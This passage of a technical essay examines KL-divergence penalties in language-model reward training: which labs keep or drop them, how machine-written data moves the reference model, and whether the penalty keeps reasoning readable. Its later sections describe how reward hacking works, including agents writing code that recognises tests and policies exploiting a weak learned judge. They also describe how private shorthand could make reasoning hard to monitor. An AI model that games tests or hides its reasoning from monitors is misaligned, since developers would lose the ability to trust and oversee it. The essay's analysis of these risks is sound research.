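Many developers remove the penalty because they expect higher scores without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Dymetman notes that DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty, which its developers consider too conservative for long reasoning. *SWE-Master* (2026) removes it when training software-engineering agents so that they can pursue the reward more aggressively. The Allen Institute for AI removed it for its open model Olmo 3 (2025) and reported no instability or over-optimisation as a result.

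Some of the lost performance may come from how the software calculates the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared versions of the calculation by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with β = 0.1. Every version whose gradient was correct on average beat the common version, which adds r − 1 − ln r to the loss. A developer who tried only the common version might have blamed the penalty itself for losses caused by how it was calculated.

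Developers also drop the penalty to save computation, because calculating it requires running the reference policy on every answer. The Korean company NAVER Cloud gives this reason in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) for removing the penalty from training with verifiable rewards. It also found in early experiments that the penalty kept the model from exploring varied behaviour. The French company Mistral dropped the penalty when training its reasoning model Magistral (2025) because the policy moved far from the reference anyway, which made the extra computation hard to justify.

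The saving is probably modest. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as scoring it, and writing a token takes about as much as scoring it. A reference policy therefore adds about a quarter to the total computation, plus the memory for a second model. It adds less to the running time, because models write answers slowly, one token at a time, and NAVER says this stage usually takes most of the time. The added computation is also far smaller than the amount Jermyn objected to in quantilizing, which grows exponentially with the number of nats. Developers also run extra models when they find them useful. DeepSeek ran more than ten as teachers in a single training stage for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

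Stability is a reason to keep the penalty but also to change it, because the r − 1 − ln r estimate can itself disrupt training. If the policy writes a token to which it gives a thousandth of the reference's probability, the estimate pushes that token's probability back up with a weight of 999. Such tokens are rare, so most updates are small and a few are very large. DeepSeek's correction in V3.2 cuts the weight to about ln 1,000, or 6.9, and makes the average gradient match that of the usual KL divergence.

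NAVER kept a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.1) for training on human preferences, where it prioritised stability over exploration. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a language model for catalyst research, keeps the penalty to prevent degraded language, formatting errors and outputs that exploit the reward. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO training collapsed without a penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task. A penalty on distance from a recent copy of the policy prevented the collapse, and the models were trained from scratch, so a developer can get this kind of stability without staying close to human behaviour.

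The table lists the published choices. The values of β are only roughly comparable, because rewards differ in scale.

| Recipe | KL penalty | β | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Kept | 0.02 | Limits exploitation of the judge |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Kept, with a new reference every 400 steps | 0.001 | Balances exploration and stability |
| DAPO (2025) | Removed | 0 | Too conservative for long reasoning |
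| Magistral (2025) | Removed | 0 | Policy diverges anyway; computing cost |
| *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, verifiable rewards | Removed | 0 | Exploration; computing cost |
| *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, human preferences | Kept | 0.1 | Stability |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Removed | 0 | Freer updates |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varied by subject | Low or 0 for mathematics | Scores |
| *SWE-Master* | Removed | 0 | Freer pursuit of the reward |
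| *CatalyticMLLM* | Kept | Above 0 | Language, format and stability |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, final stage | KL from specialist models is the training objective | – | Combines the specialists' skills |

### How the reference stopped being human

Reasoning models now often learn from machine-written solutions before reward training begins. DeepSeek's R1, the successor to R1-Zero, is a well-documented case:

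1. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable.
2. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results.
3. The base model learned from these solutions and then went through reward training.
4. DeepSeek sampled new solutions from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation.
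5. The base model learned from this larger collection and went through a second round of reward training.

The mathematics examples in the larger collection average about 6,100 tokens and total 2.4 billion. A model trained on them has learned much of what earlier reward training produced, and a KL penalty measured from that model excludes those gains. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and learning from machine-written solutions raises its success rate to 60%. Making success certain then takes a divergence of only 0.5 nats from the new reference, compared with 6.9 nats from the base model, because most of the change happened in a stage without a penalty.

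The new reference may still sound human, because people edited some of the examples and DeepSeek asked for reasoning in the first person. But its skill at solving problems comes partly from reward training, so a policy that stays close to the new reference is not limited to what the original human prior could do.

Even the base model may no longer be a model of human behaviour. NAVER added machine-written Korean text to the first two stages of HyperCLOVA X THINK's pre-training. In the third stage, it added long chains of reasoning written by its own models, after filtering out the poor examples. The model had therefore learned to predict successful machine reasoning before its reward training started.

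Replacing the reference during training takes the policy even further from the original reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek and ProRL among those who do this explicitly, and finds that the methods behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models do it implicitly. It also proves that training with a fixed reference can take exponentially longer in some cases.

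DeepSeek-V4 uses KL divergence for a different purpose. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each of several fields, such as mathematics and programming, using rewards. It then trains a single student model to minimise

w₁ · KL(π ‖ E₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ E₂) + … + w_N · KL(π ‖ E_N),

where π is the student, each E is a specialist and each w is the weight given to that specialist. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of the specialist relevant to the task. The KL term now passes on the results of reward training, where it once restrained them. Suppose a specialist solves a problem 90% of the time and the base model solves it once in 1,000 attempts. A student that matches the specialist exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but at least 5.9 nats from the base model.

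### Readability and monitoring

When a policy moves away from human-like text, people can lose the ability to follow its reasoning. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, despite a KL penalty of 0.001. Its base model had learned both languages, and its reward didn't depend on which one it used.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. A chain of reasoning with a fifth of its words in another language gets a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. DeepSeek measured the effect in one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same early examples as R1. The extra reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the language became steadily more mixed as training continued. The mathematics score was about the same with the reward, and the programming score was slightly lower.

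A reward like this encourages one human habit and leaves the policy free to change in other ways, whereas a KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model. When NAVER removed the KL penalty, it likewise rewarded answers for matching the prompt's language and following formatting rules. In V3.2, DeepSeek found that excluding very unlikely tokens during training, and applying the same exclusion when updating the policy, also kept the language consistent.

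But reasoning written entirely in English can still make no sense to a reader. DeepSeek found some of its model's output chaotic and hard to read, and filtered out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before using it as training data. DeepSeek also suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of "current human priors". If so, making the reasoning readable could discard something useful, although the language experiment found only a small loss.

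Readable reasoning matters for safety because developers can monitor it for signs that a model plans to cheat or cause harm. A KL penalty might help keep reasoning readable. If a policy writes 1,000 tokens of private shorthand and the reference gives each token a chance of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is about 6,900 nats. Even with β = 0.001, the penalty is 6.9 units of reward, more than a correct answer earns. However, a reference model with the shorthand in its context may start to predict it, as the base model did with the silent teacher's empty messages. If the average divergence then falls to 0.1 nats per token, the penalty is only 0.1 units, and resetting the reference to the current policy would remove even that.

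In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. This is a concern, but it isn't evidence about the KL penalty, because OpenAI has not published how far the model diverges from any reference. Reasoning can also become harder to monitor for other reasons, such as a model needing to write down fewer steps.

Human-like reasoning can also mislead. DeepSeek designed R1's reasoning to sound like a person thinking aloud because users found this more engaging, but it warns that the style may lead them to trust the model too much. Even if a penalty preserved this style, the written reasoning might not be how the model reached its answer.

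### Can developers afford the penalty?

Developers of a general assistant can usually keep the penalty, because beating the reference model's typical answer takes only a nat or two of KL divergence, and the reward comes from a learned judge that the policy can exploit. When DeepSeek trained a model to maximise a learned judge's helpfulness score, the score kept rising while the model got worse at programming. For R1, DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. Limiting the number of steps acts as a soft limit on KL divergence, so even a developer that uses a negligible penalty may limit divergence when it distrusts the reward.

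It is less clear how much protection the penalty gives. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 against a learned judge, with no penalty and with four values of β from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge's scores, the policies exploited the weaker judge to a similar extent in every case. Yet in one of Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the penalty prevented a collapse in the model's score. So the penalty can be worth having as an easy safeguard, but developers can't rely on it to make up for a poor judge.

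The case that the penalty needlessly limits performance is stronger for checkable mathematics and code, where an answer can be correct however strange the route to it. The ordinary penalty roughly halved the improvement in mathematics for Li and colleagues, and a developer with strong competitors would be unlikely to accept such a loss. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and International Olympiad in Informatics, using a recipe that allows the penalty on mathematics to be weak or absent.

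A much weaker penalty, such as R1's, reduces performance only slightly and may still help a developer who wants one model for many purposes. Li and colleagues' results with their modified penalty suggest that even a weak penalty preserves much of a model's general knowledge, but it won't keep mathematical performance near human level.

For the hardest problems, filtering the training data may be more restrictive than the penalty. Before training with verifiable rewards, NAVER had its starting model attempt each problem several times, and discarded those the model never or always solved. During training, NAVER also dropped any problem on which every sampled answer was wrong, so the policy learned nothing directly from its hardest problems, whatever the value of β.

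The penalty adds up over long tasks. Even at β = 0.001, an agent that writes 50,000 tokens while repairing a program loses one unit of reward if it diverges by 0.02 nats per token. This may be why SWE-Master omits the penalty, as Lambert's team did for their terminal agent. But *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that, on tasks requiring many rounds of interaction, the penalty made no noticeable difference to success during training.

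A KL penalty is also a limited safeguard against cheating by agents. Suppose a programming agent can earn its reward by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the reference model does this once in 200 attempts, doing it every time adds only 5.3 nats of KL divergence. A long, honest repair could easily add more. The penalty would then be smaller for cheating than for the honest repair, because people sometimes cheat this way and the code looks ordinary. Better tests would help more than a stronger penalty.

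New scientific results are the strongest incentive to accept a large divergence. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI, 2026). Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

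Leading developers are competing for results like these, and a penalty that made such results noticeably less likely would be hard to justify commercially. But closed labs do not publish how far their models diverge from a reference model, so we can't tell how much divergence the results required. Larger base models, longer reasoning, tools and repeated attempts could all have contributed, and systems such as FunSearch have beaten human records without any further training of their language model.

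Developers could provide the missing figure with fairly little work. They would need to save the original base model, have it score a few thousand of the final model's answers, and publish the average total divergence for each kind of task. If a model was trained on machine-written text during pre-training, the comparison should use a version saved before that text was introduced. Otherwise, the measurement would leave out part of the distance from human behaviour.
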